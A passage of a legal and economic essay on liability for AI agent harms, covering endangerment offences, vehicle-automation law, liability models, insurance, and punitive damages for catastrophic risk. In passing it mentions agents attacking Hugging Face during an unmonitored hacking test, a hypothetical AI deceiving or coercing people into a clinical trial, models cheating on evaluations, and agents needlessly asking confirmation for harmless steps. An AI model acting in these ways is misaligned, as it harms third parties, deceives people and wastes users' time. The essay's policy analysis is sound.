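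Endangerment offences forbid risky conduct, but Fateh-Moghadam considers them one-sided because they reduce risk without encouraging innovation. He would accept them only in particular fields, for example to ban autonomous weapons or to punish companies that sell care robots without a special permit. He would also allow precautions, modelled on the rules for genetic engineering, against a future AI that people could no longer control. Everywhere else he prefers ordinary negligence.

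He is also wary of easing the prosecutor's burden of proof. Prosecutions of doctors often fail because nobody can prove that correct treatment would have saved the patient, and lawyers do not regard those acquittals as an intolerable gap.

The comparison with doctors is weaker than it looks, because the same flaw in an agent can harm patients in many hospitals. A court may then be almost sure that the developer killed somebody and still have to acquit. An endangerment offence would let the court convict the developer of taking a forbidden risk, which the evidence does prove. The sentence could also be lower, as it is for drunk driving, which carries at most one year in prison, compared with five for negligent homicide.

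This argument supports an offence that does not depend on harm. Hilgendorf's condition that harm must occur makes punishment partly a matter of luck, and critics object that defendants may be punished for an outcome they could not have foreseen. The condition would, however, keep prosecutors from investigating releases that hurt nobody.

### Vague wording and too many crimes

Article 103 of the German constitution requires a statute to define a crime before anyone commits it. If a statute demanded "adequate safeguards", developers would have little idea what they had to do. The law of negligence is hardly more precise, but people usually face a charge of negligence only after something has gone wrong. If an offence did not require harm, every release would come under suspicion.

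Hilgendorf proposes a testing body modelled on the TÜV, the organisations that inspect German cars, so that developers would know what they had to do before a release. But in 1974 the criminal lawyer Horn warned that under a similar system proposed for medicines, companies might do only what the inspectors check and neglect their own research into dangers. The professors' draft partly guarded against this by still requiring manufacturers with clearance to take due care.

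Sachoulidou worries that an offence aimed at learning systems would discourage learning, which is how these systems improve. She also warns against over-criminalisation, since criminal law should be a last resort. The German lawyer Ibold instead proposes fining companies that violate the AI Act's technical standards. Fines are easier to impose than prison sentences, but a rich company may treat them as a cost of doing business.

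An offence limited to manufacturers would not cover people who build bots at home and spread them online. An offence that applied to everyone would also cover hobbyists and researchers, so it would need a threshold based on what the agent can do.

### Who should write the law?

Sachoulidou doubts that either national parliaments or the EU is well placed to write such an offence. Criminal law differs from country to country, so one would expect national parliaments to lead, but most EU countries do not build AI systems and may lack the expertise. Countries also regulate aircraft and medicines they do not make, so this objection is not decisive.

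Jurisdiction may be a bigger problem, because the leading developers are mostly American or Chinese. Germany's Federal Court of Justice held in 2014 that a crime of merely creating an abstract danger is not committed in Germany just because the danger could materialise there. A German law could cover companies that sell agents in Germany, but it might not apply to a test in California.

The EU has limited powers over criminal law. Under Article 83 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, it can set minimum rules for a list of serious cross-border crimes. It can also set them in a policy area it has already harmonised, if criminal law is essential to make the policy work. In 2024 Sachoulidou thought it premature to use this second power for most AI systems, with self-driving vehicles as a possible exception.

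The AI Act has since harmonised much of the field, but the Commission's power to fine providers is so new that nobody can yet show that fines are insufficient. The other power, which covers crimes listed in the treaty, may be more promising for computer break-ins because the list already includes computer crime. It would not help with an agent that orders the wrong drug.

### Britain's immunity for the person in the car

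Under Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, the government may authorise a car that can drive itself safely and legally in specified places and circumstances. While an authorised car is driving itself in those conditions, the person in the driving seat commits no offence through the way it drives. This immunity normally ends if the car signals the person to take over and the time allowed runs out. It does not cover unpaid tolls, or people who tamper with the car to make it drive itself where it has no authorisation. A drunk user can still be guilty of drink-driving.

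Each authorised car must have a company responsible for keeping it safe and legal. If the company gives the government false safety information, or withholds information it has to provide, it commits a crime unless it proves that it took all reasonable precautions. The government must also be able to require the company to name an individual responsible for the information. That person is also guilty and faces up to five years in prison, unless they prove the same defence.

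The maximum sentence rises to 14 years if the missing information would have revealed a heightened risk of a particular kind of dangerous incident, and such an incident then kills or seriously injures someone. The defendant must prove that the earlier offence no longer had a significant effect on the risk, while the prosecutor does not have to show that the government would have taken the car off the road. This shifts much of the uncertainty about causation onto the company that hid the information.

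The Act also contains an endangerment offence. Anyone who uses a driverless vehicle on the road without an authorised system and a licensed operator overseeing the journey faces up to two years in prison, even if nobody is hurt. If the vehicle kills someone, the maximum sentence is life imprisonment.

None of these rules was in force in June 2026. The government cannot authorise any car until Parliament has approved a statement of safety principles. Lightwood promised to present that statement in 2027 (*New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles*, 2026), and the law firm CMS expects the full system in the second half of that year (*UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*). Companies have been able to seek permits for driverless taxis since May 2026, but London's first robotaxi service did not use that route and still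 has a human driver, according to Popa's *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* (2026).

### The French and German rules

France adopted its exemption in 2021, and it has been in force since September 2022 at the latest. Drivers are not criminally liable for offences that occur while an automated system controls the car under the conditions set by law, but they must be ready to take over when the system signals them to. If they do not respond, the system must carry out a manoeuvre that minimises the danger. The manufacturer is criminally liable for unintentional deaths or injuries that the car causes while driving itself, but only if fault is established, so liability is not strict. The rule still directs prosecutors to the manufacturer, whom the prosecutors in Tempe chose not to charge.

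Germany grants no comparable immunity, so if somebody dies, the ordinary law of negligence applies to everyone involved. Under the 2017 amendments to its Road Traffic Act, drivers may turn their attention away from the road, but they must take over at once if the car signals them to or if the conditions for automated driving obviously no longer exist. In 2019, Fateh-Moghadam could find few other binding standards for AI. The 2021 amendments allow driverless vehicles only in approved operating areas. A human supervisor must be able to switch the vehicle off remotely, and the manufacturer must analyse its risks and protect it against cyberattacks.

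### Could agents have a licence too?

Licensing settles part of the question of permitted risk in advance. When an authority approves a car for certain roads, it accepts the residual risk of using the car there, so a court does not have to decide after a death whether the car should have been on the road. The British government will be able to suspend or withdraw its authorisation if a car commits a traffic violation or is no longer safe.

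The pharmacy agent could have a similar licence, because it does one job in one kind of place. A general-purpose agent may both book flights and search a company's network for weaknesses. No authority licenses such agents, and it is hard to see what the equivalent of an operating area would be. A licence could instead specify what the agent can access, for example allowing it to read files but not to run commands on other people's computers.

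Immunity for users would also have to depend on such limits. It would be fair to a hospital that runs an approved pharmacy agent as instructed, but would make little sense for someone who gives a general-purpose agent every password in the company, since that user has created much of the danger.

Britain's offences about safety information would be easier to adapt. A regulator can punish a developer for concealing a failed test even if nobody can reliably measure how safe the agent is overall. Naming a responsible individual in advance would also reduce the problem of many hands. But a developer who never ran the test has nothing to conceal, so the regulator would need the power to order tests as well.

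Legislators could also draw on the British rule on traffic violations, but they would have to change it. An authorised car commits a violation if it does something that would be an offence if a human driver did it, and the government can then fine the company. The Act assumes that nothing can be proved about the imaginary driver's state of mind, so the rule works for speeding, which requires no intent, but not for breaking into a computer, which does. A law for agents would have to define a forbidden intrusion by what the agent did.

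Legislators could also write a narrow endangerment offence, like the British offence of using a driverless vehicle without licensed oversight. For example, they could forbid companies to test an agent's hacking abilities with its safeguards switched off unless someone monitors the test throughout. Monitored tests would remain legal, and developers would know what the law required. If nobody was monitoring OpenAI's agents in July, the company would have broken such a law before the agents attacked Hugging Face.

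## Which rules give developers a reason to invest in safety

If parliament made it a crime to run an unmonitored hacking test, developers would have an obvious reason to monitor their tests. Most liability rules work less directly, because courts apply them after something has gone wrong, while the developer decides beforehand how much to spend on preventing it. Economists have studied such decisions since the 1970s, and a simple numerical example illustrates most of their results.

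### The Hand formula

In January 1944 a barge loaded with flour broke loose in New York harbour, hit a tanker and sank. Its attendant had gone ashore the previous afternoon. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Judge Learned Hand had to decide whether the barge's owner had been careless to leave nobody on board. He compared the burden of a precaution (B) with the probability of an accident without it (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L). It is careless to omit the precaution if

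B < P × L.

Hand concluded that somebody should have been on board during working hours, because the harbour was crowded with wartime traffic.

Most precautions only make an accident less likely, so economists now compare the cost of each extra precaution with the expected harm it prevents. Suppose a developer is about to release an agent that might cause an accident costing other people $200 million. The table lists the developer's options, with amounts in millions of dollars. Expected harm is the chance of the accident multiplied by $200 million.

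| Precautions | Cost | Chance of accident | Expected harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 10% | 20 | 20 |
| Testing | 2 | 4% | 8 | 10 |
| Testing and monitoring | 5 | 2% | 4 | 9 |
| Testing, monitoring and containment | 9 | 1.5% | 3 | 12 |

Testing costs $2 million and prevents $12 million of expected harm. Monitoring costs another $3 million and prevents another $4 million. Containment would cost $4 million more and prevent only $1 million, so a careful developer tests and monitors but leaves out containment. The remaining 2% is the residual risk.

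The formula requires a price for every loss, including deaths, which many lawyers find hard to accept. It also requires probabilities that may be unknown for a new agent. But anyone who decides how much to spend on safety is weighing the cost against the harm it might prevent, even if they never write the comparison down.

### The developer's cheapest choice

Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, writes the problem as choosing a level of spending *x* that minimises

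x + p(x)h,

where *h* is the harm and *p(x)* is the chance of it at that level of spending. Under strict liability the developer pays both parts of this sum, so its cheapest choice is also the best one for society. Under negligence it pays for the harm only if its precautions fall below the standard that the court sets.

The next table shows what each choice would cost the developer, again in millions of dollars, with the cheapest in bold. Permitted risk is a criminal doctrine, but the table applies it as if it also determined who pays.

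| Precautions | Permitted risk, standard set at testing | Negligence, standard set at monitoring | Strict liability | Strict liability, developer has only $50 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 20 | 20 | 5 |
| Testing | **2** | 10 | 10 | **4** |
| Testing and monitoring | 5 | **5** | **9** | 6 |
| All three | 9 | 9 | 12 | 9.75 |

If courts permit the release of any tested agent, the developer tests but doesn't monitor. This saves it $3 million, while other people bear an extra $4 million of expected harm. The cause is the low standard. If permitted risk required monitoring, the figures would be the same as in the negligence column. Shavell finds that injurers who know a standard is too low will meet it and do no more.

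A standard that is too high does less damage. If courts demanded all three precautions, complying would cost $9 million. The developer could instead test and monitor without containment and pay for any accident. That would also cost $9 million, with $5 million for the precautions and $4 million in expected damages. If containment cost slightly more, the developer would therefore prefer to be negligent.

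To set the right standard of care, a court has to know what every precaution costs and how well it works, whereas under strict liability it only has to know the harm. This is a strong argument for strict liability in AI, where the developer usually knows far more about its agent than a judge does. Strict liability also gives developers a reason to take precautions that a court could not observe, such as making sure night staff read alarms attentively.

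### Whether to release the agent at all

Suppose the release is worth $7 million to the developer before it pays for precautions or harm. Under negligence, the developer spends $5 million and keeps $2 million, so it goes ahead. Under strict liability, the release would cost it $9 million, so it cancels. Cancelling is also better for society, because the release would create $9 million of costs for a benefit of $7 million.

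The main result of *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell, 1980) is that both rules can lead people to take the right precautions, but under negligence people engage in the dangerous activity too often. In Shavell's example, careful drivers pay nothing under negligence when they injure a pedestrian, so they may go for a drive on a whim. Likewise, a court may ask whether a developer tested its agent properly, but it will seldom ask whether the developer sold too many copies.

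The argument assumes that the developer receives the full value of its agent. If hospitals and patients gain another $5 million that they do not pay for, the release is worth a total of $12 million. Society would be $3 million better off with the agent, but a strictly liable developer would still cancel it. This seems to be the best economic argument for permitted risk, since permitted risk leaves some of the cost with the public when the public also gets some of the benefit. A subsidy could also get the agent released without weakening the developer's reason to take care, but legislators would have to know how much benefit the developer isn't paid for.

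Liability matters less if the people at risk are customers who know how dangerous each product is. Shavell imagines diners who know the risk of food poisoning at every restaurant. They avoid the dirty ones, so the owners keep their kitchens clean even without the threat of a lawsuit. If diners know only the average risk, a clean restaurant gains nothing from its extra work. Published results such as Gray Swan's let customers compare agents, so they may give developers some of the same incentive as liability. They do little for Hugging Face, which was not OpenAI's customer in that test and could not have protected itself by buying a safer agent.

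### Developers that cannot pay, or pay only a share

The last column of the table describes a developer that goes bankrupt if it has to pay more than $50 million. Testing is worth the cost because it lowers the developer's expected payment from $5 million to $2 million. Monitoring would cost $3 million and lower the expected payment by only another $1 million, so the developer only tests, even though it is legally liable for all the harm. For simplicity, the figures do not subtract spending on precautions from the money available to pay victims.

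With these numbers, a strictly liable developer monitors its agent only if it has at least $150 million to lose, and does not test it if it has less than about $33 million. A negligence rule that requires monitoring works better for poorer companies. A developer with $75 million will then monitor, because doing so frees it from paying anything. The largest AI companies can pay $200 million, but many of the firms that build agents on their models cannot.

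Dividing the cost can weaken a rich company's incentive in the same way. If the model developer and the agent builder each pay half, the developer has $100 million at stake, and testing alone is again its cheapest choice. Shavell shows that a negligence rule avoids this problem when each firm acts independently and the courts set the right standards. A firm that has met its standard pays nothing, so each firm knows it will pay the full cost if it alone is careless. Under strict liability, the firms could solve the problem by contract, for instance if the builder agreed to pay for monitoring and the developer for testing.

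Legislators could also make a richer company liable for harm caused by a poorer one whose conduct it can influence. This rule would make sense for a model developer that can inspect a small builder's agent and cut off its access to the model. It would be less fair, and less useful, if the builder had downloaded the model and the developer could no longer control how it was used.

Victims can take precautions too. A company that expects full compensation for every break-in has less reason to protect its passwords. Courts can address this by reducing or refusing compensation to careless victims. But Shavell proves that no rule based only on how much care each side took can also lead both sides to limit their risky activities as much as they should. For agents this is probably a minor problem, since few people want companies to use the internet much less.

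### Uncertain standards

So far the developer has known exactly what the courts would require. In reality it would have to guess, and the guess could lead it to take more care. Suppose other developers only test, but there is some chance that a court would also insist on monitoring. A developer that only tests pays $2 million, plus $8 million of expected damages multiplied by that chance. Monitoring costs $5 million and is certainly enough. The developer therefore monitors if it thinks the chance of a strict court is above

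3 ÷ 8 = 37.5%.

A vague standard can be better than a clear one that is too low, but it can also lead to waste. According to Shavell, injurers who fear a mistaken verdict often take more care than they should, because a little extra care reduces both the chance of an accident and the chance that a court will blame them for it. Developers might, for example, write long reports mainly for use in court, or make their agents ask for confirmation of every harmless step. Strict liability does not have this effect, since paperwork would not excuse the developer.

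Uncertain causation also distorts incentives. In the pharmacy example, where skipping the allergy test caused about three of the four deaths, a German criminal court would hold the developer responsible for none of them and a civil court for all four. Shavell describes a third approach, in which the developer pays in proportion to the probability that it caused the harm. It would pay three quarters of the damages for each of the four deaths, which adds up to full damages for three deaths, about the number its carelessness caused. This approach works only if the court can estimate the probability, but courts already have to do that to decide whether it is above one half.

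### Reasons to hide or avoid test results

A developer cares about the harm it expects to pay for, which may be much less than the harm it causes. If victims can trace only one accident in four to the agent, the developer expects to pay $50 million for each $200 million accident, so it stops at testing, as the poor company does. The economist's remedy is to raise damages for the accidents that are traced. Here the developer would have to pay $800 million for each one. Shavell accepts punitive damages for this purpose, but regards them as generally harmful when the injurer had no chance of escaping notice.

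Fault-based rules can reward a developer for not testing its agent. Strict liability gives the developer a reason to look for dangers, because it pays for harm whether or not it knew of them. Even under strict liability, however, a developer that deletes its logs after an accident may prevent victims from showing that its agent was involved, unless the court holds the missing records against it.

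There is good evidence that hiding information from the public prevents lawsuits. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) collects reports of injuries and malfunctions involving medical devices. It normally publishes them, but between 1999 and 2019 it let manufacturers file summaries for about 100 types of device in a database that the public could not see. *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2024) found 5.8 million reports in that database, compared with 8.2 million in the public one. The more public reports a device had, the more likely its maker was to face a large lawsuit, but additional hidden reports did not affect that likelihood.

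The FDA had meant to reduce its staff's workload, and people in the industry told the researchers that companies did not commonly use the database to hide serious incidents. Deliberate hiding would have had the same effect on lawsuits. The finding probably carries over to AI, where lawyers and victims also depend on what developers disclose. For example, Rob Bonta's complaint against OpenAI draws on the company's own admissions, and a more secretive company might have given him less to quote.

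Lawsuits can also discourage repairs. Galasso and Luo report that lawyers advise companies to think carefully before redesigning a product during a lawsuit, because the victims may use the new design as evidence that the old one was defective. An AI developer that waited for a case to end before correcting its agent would endanger everyone who used it in the meantime. Courts should therefore be reluctant to treat a quick repair as an admission that the agent was defective.

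### Prison for the people in charge

Criminal liability could influence people at a company too poor to pay damages. Bankruptcy can leave the company's victims unpaid, but neither bankruptcy nor insurance spares a manager from prison. Criminal liability could also influence managers who expect to leave before a civil court orders the company to pay.

The threat may be weak, though, because convictions are unlikely. Suppose prosecutors would convict a manager after one accident in 20. A manager who releases the agent without precautions has a 10% chance of causing the accident, so her risk of conviction is one in 200. Criminologists generally find that people respond more to the likelihood of getting caught than to the length of the sentence. And if courts treat testing as sufficient, the manager is safe from conviction once she has ordered the tests, so she has no more reason than the company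 to pay for monitoring.

The strict liability offences that Krook proposes would probably make managers too cautious instead. Even if the manager had tested and monitored the agent, she would face a 2% chance of an accident for which she might go to prison. A company can weigh the cost of an accident against its profits, but few employees would risk prison for their salary. The manager would therefore probably insist on containment as well, although it costs more than it saves, or refuse to release an agent that would do a great deal of good.

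### What insurance changes

An insured developer still has a reason to be careful if the insurer can see which precautions it takes, because the price of cover then depends on them. Ignoring the insurer's own costs, full cover for the agent would cost $20 million without precautions, $8 million with testing, $4 million with monitoring and $3 million with containment. Adding the cost of the precautions gives the same totals as before, so the developer chooses monitoring. Insurers may also inspect their customers, as they do when they insure boilers and buildings.

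If an insurer cannot see what precautions a developer takes, it has to charge careful and careless developers the same premium. A fully insured developer would then save money by taking no precautions. To protect themselves, insurers cover only part of the loss, which leaves developers some reason to take care.

A company with $50 million has little reason to buy full insurance, because three quarters of the payout would be money it could never have paid victims itself. Legislators could make the insurance compulsory. If premiums reflected the company's precautions, testing and monitoring would cost it $9 million in total, including the premium, compared with $10 million for testing alone, so it would choose to monitor as well. But if insurers could not observe the precautions, compulsory full insurance would remove even its reason to test.

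Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, takes nuclear power as a precedent and recommends clear liability and compulsory insurance for AI, though not as a substitute for regulation. American reactor operators must buy insurance, and they must all contribute to a common fund if the damage from an accident at any plant exceeds that plant's coverage. Each operator therefore has a financial interest in the safety of the others. However, compulsory insurance achieves little if nobody can sue the insured company. In *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, their comments on a Californian report about advanced AI, Weil and Arnold (2025) object to the idea that insurance alone would make companies bear the costs they cause.

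Some insurers are trying to avoid the risk. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policies for American insurers, introduced an optional exclusion for generative AI. According to the law firm Fenwick, the exclusion removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury from a business's general liability policy. *AEye on Coverage* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Jones Day, reports that the insurer Berkley has written an exclusion it calls "absolute". Insurance Journal (2026) reported in July that filings for such exclusions were increasing, but that nobody would know how widely insurers were using them until businesses began renewing their policies.

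The wording of insurance exclusions matters for deployers as well as developers. Independent Agent's *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026* describes definitions that do not distinguish a company's internal AI tools from services it buys from others. A hospital could therefore lose its cover because of a model supplied by another company. Jones Day notes that cyber or property policies may still cover business interruptions involving AI.

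An insurance exclusion does not reduce anyone's liability. A rich developer without insurance has to pay for accidents itself, so it has a strong reason to monitor its agent. A poor one is in the situation described in the last column of the table, and its victims go without most of their compensation. The exclusions also mean that fewer insurers will inspect agents or reward safe ones with lower premiums. The exclusions are therefore weak evidence that AI is too dangerous to insure, but they are a good reason to doubt that insurers will soon take over supervising developers.

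Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, criticises the common argument that developers should be strictly liable because negligence is hard to prove. Strict liability may make agents safer, but Geistfeld argues that it could hurt the people it is supposed to protect if it greatly increases what they pay to insure against injury. Lawsuits are an expensive form of insurance. Several estimates that Shavell cites suggest that for every dollar a victim receives, lawyers, courts and the parties use up at least another. The objection is serious for customers, who pay for the developer's insurance through higher prices, but much less so for strangers, who bear the risk without buying anything.

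### Harm too large for anyone to pay

A sufficiently large disaster would bankrupt any company. In Noema, the American law professor Gabriel Weil gives the example of an AI system that kills a million people. Once a company expects to lose everything, it has no financial reason to care whether the disaster might be even worse. If a disaster killed everyone, nobody would be left to bring a lawsuit.

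Weil therefore wants courts to make developers pay for catastrophic risks earlier, when a related but smaller accident happens. Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* gives the example of an AI system that cannot find enough volunteers for a clinical trial it is running. Instead of reporting this, the system deceives or coerces people into taking part, and some of them fall ill. They can sue for their injuries, but a system that deceives people to reach its goal might have done far more harm, and Weil would make the developer pay for that risk too.

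Each victim's share of the punitive damages, *S*, would be

S = N × (CP ÷ CT) × (EP ÷ EA).

*N* is the catastrophic harm that a reasonable person would have expected when the company trained or released the system. *CP* is the victim's ordinary compensation, and *CT* is the total payable harm that one would have expected. The last fraction gives more weight to accidents closely related to the catastrophe. *EP* is 1 if precautions that halve the victim's risk also halve the catastrophic risk, and 0.2 if they reduce the catastrophic risk by only 10%. *EA* is the average of *EP* over all payable harms.

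Suppose the monitored agent also carries a one-in-a-million chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, so that *N* is $1 million. If the $200 million accident happens, *CP* is $200 million. Its chance was 2%, so *CT* is $4 million. With the last fraction equal to 1, the punitive damages are

1 million × (200 ÷ 4) = $50 million.

The developer had a 2% chance of paying them, so its expected payment was $1 million, equal to the expected cost of the catastrophe. For rare accidents, it would be a mistake to treat *CT* as the harm the system has actually done, as Weil does in suggesting that *CT* is easy to estimate. With $200 million as *CT*, the developer would pay only $1 million after the accident, and its expected payment would be $20,000.

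The proposal gives the right incentive in theory, but a court would have to know *N*. Weil hopes evaluators can estimate it by testing whether a model can cause a particular kind of catastrophe and whether it would. METR's doubts about its own methods suggest that such estimates would be very rough. Also, if each of eight billion lives is valued at $10 million, a one-in-a-million risk of human extinction has an expected cost of $80 billion, so most developers could not pay the punitive damages either.

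American courts could not simply adopt the formula, because they normally reserve punitive damages for conduct much worse than ordinary carelessness. The Supreme Court also said in 2003 that few awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional. German courts do not award punitive damages, and in 1992 the Federal Court of Justice refused to enforce a Californian award of them.

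Companies could also eliminate the small accidents that lead to punitive damages without doing much about the catastrophic risk, as Weil concedes in an online discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*. For example, a developer could train a model to avoid petty deception in clinical trials while leaving its more dangerous tendencies alone. Weil's answer is to give great weight to how closely each accident is related to the catastrophe, but courts would find this the hardest quantity to measure. On the Institute for Law & AI blog, he also accepts that the method has trouble with catastrophes that are unlikely to give any warning, and that liability cannot make a laboratory pay when its progress leads its rivals to be less careful.

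Catastrophe bonds, which insurers already use for hurricanes and earthquakes, might provide some of the money. Investors put up a sum in advance and earn a high return, but lose their money if the disaster happens. Reti and Weil (2026), in *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable*, propose similar bonds for AI, with lower payments for developers that score well on an independent safety index. They guess that investors would demand a return of 10–14% a year. At that rate, five companies each paying $10 million annually would secure $350–500 million in coverage. That would cover the accident in the table but fall far short of the losses from a catastrophe. The index may be more useful than the coverage, because it would reward developers financially for taking precautions before anything went wrong.

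### What happened when other industries faced lawsuits

Evidence from other industries only partly supports companies' frequent warning that liability will stop them from developing useful products. *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation* (Viscusi and Moore, 1993) compared American manufacturers' liability costs with their research spending. Where liability costs were low or moderate, higher costs were associated with more research spending. At the average level, liability raised research spending relative to the size of the business by 15%. The effect became negative only where liability costs were very high.

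A likely explanation is that companies facing lawsuits look for safer designs. But the study compared different companies at roughly the same time, so part of the link may have another cause. For example, companies with novel products may spend more on both research and liability insurance.

*When does product liability risk chill innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2019) studies a sudden change, which makes it easier to separate cause from coincidence. In 1990 Vitek, the leading American maker of jaw implants, went bankrupt after its implants failed. Patients then sued DuPont, the chemical company that had supplied the material. Fearing lawsuits, other suppliers stopped selling to implant makers, who accounted for only a small part of their business.

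The researchers counted patents for implants and for other medical devices between 1985 and 1995, leaving out jaw and breast implants, which were directly involved in the lawsuits. After 1990, patents for the remaining implants fell by 36% relative to other devices. American implant makers also lost ground to foreign ones, which had better access to other suppliers. The researchers estimated that the missing devices cost at least $4.1 billion a year, without subtracting the value of any injuries avoided. In 1998 Congress exempted suppliers that had no part in designing or making the implants, and patenting recovered gradually after four or five years.

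Galasso and Luo suggest that something similar could happen in AI. A model developer that earns little from hospitals might forbid them to use its model if a single death could lead to a huge lawsuit. The builder of the pharmacy agent would then lose its supplier, however careful it had been. This is a good reason not to make the model developer pay for every mistake by a builder, but it doesn't justify exempting the developer completely, because DuPont supplied a general-purpose material, whereas a model's own behaviour may cause the accident. The parallel is also weaker when a model's weights are published, because an agent builder can keep using a model it has downloaded, while an implant maker cannot copy a polymer.

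The 2024 study of medical devices followed 45 leading companies from 1995 to 2020. During a major lawsuit, a company was about 40% less likely to apply for approval of a new product in the category the lawsuit involved. The lawsuits lasted about seven years on average. Competitors in the same category also introduced fewer products, though the effect was about half as large. Product introductions recovered after the lawsuits ended, and the decline did not spread to other categories. The companies did not patent less, and they shifted their research towards safety.

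Devices introduced during and after the lawsuits also seemed safer, because a smaller share of their reported problems involved injury or death. Galasso and Luo did not know how many people used each device, so they could not calculate the risk of injury. Still, patents and accident reports both suggest that liability changed what companies worked on more than how much they invented.

The 40% and the seven years should not be applied to AI. A developer that releases a new model every few months cannot wait seven years for a court to rule, and by then nobody may be using the agent. Most AI agents do not need official approval, as medical devices usually do, so a developer can respond to a lawsuit much faster. Counting patents would also reveal little about companies that keep their methods secret or publish them as research papers. The device makers faced claims over injuries to patients,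 while agents mostly cause losses for which victims often cannot claim.

There is still little direct evidence about AI developers, because lawsuits against them are so recent. Reti and Weil describe the cases that seven families brought in November 2025, alleging that chatbots caused psychosis and encouraged suicide, as some of the earliest tests of this liability. Gray Swan's results suggest that the law is not currently the main influence on how agents behave, since two of Google's models cheated at very different rates although the company faces the same liability for each.

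OpenAI stopped using its research model without waiting for California to sue. It may have feared a lawsuit, but it also had customers to keep and a reputation to protect.
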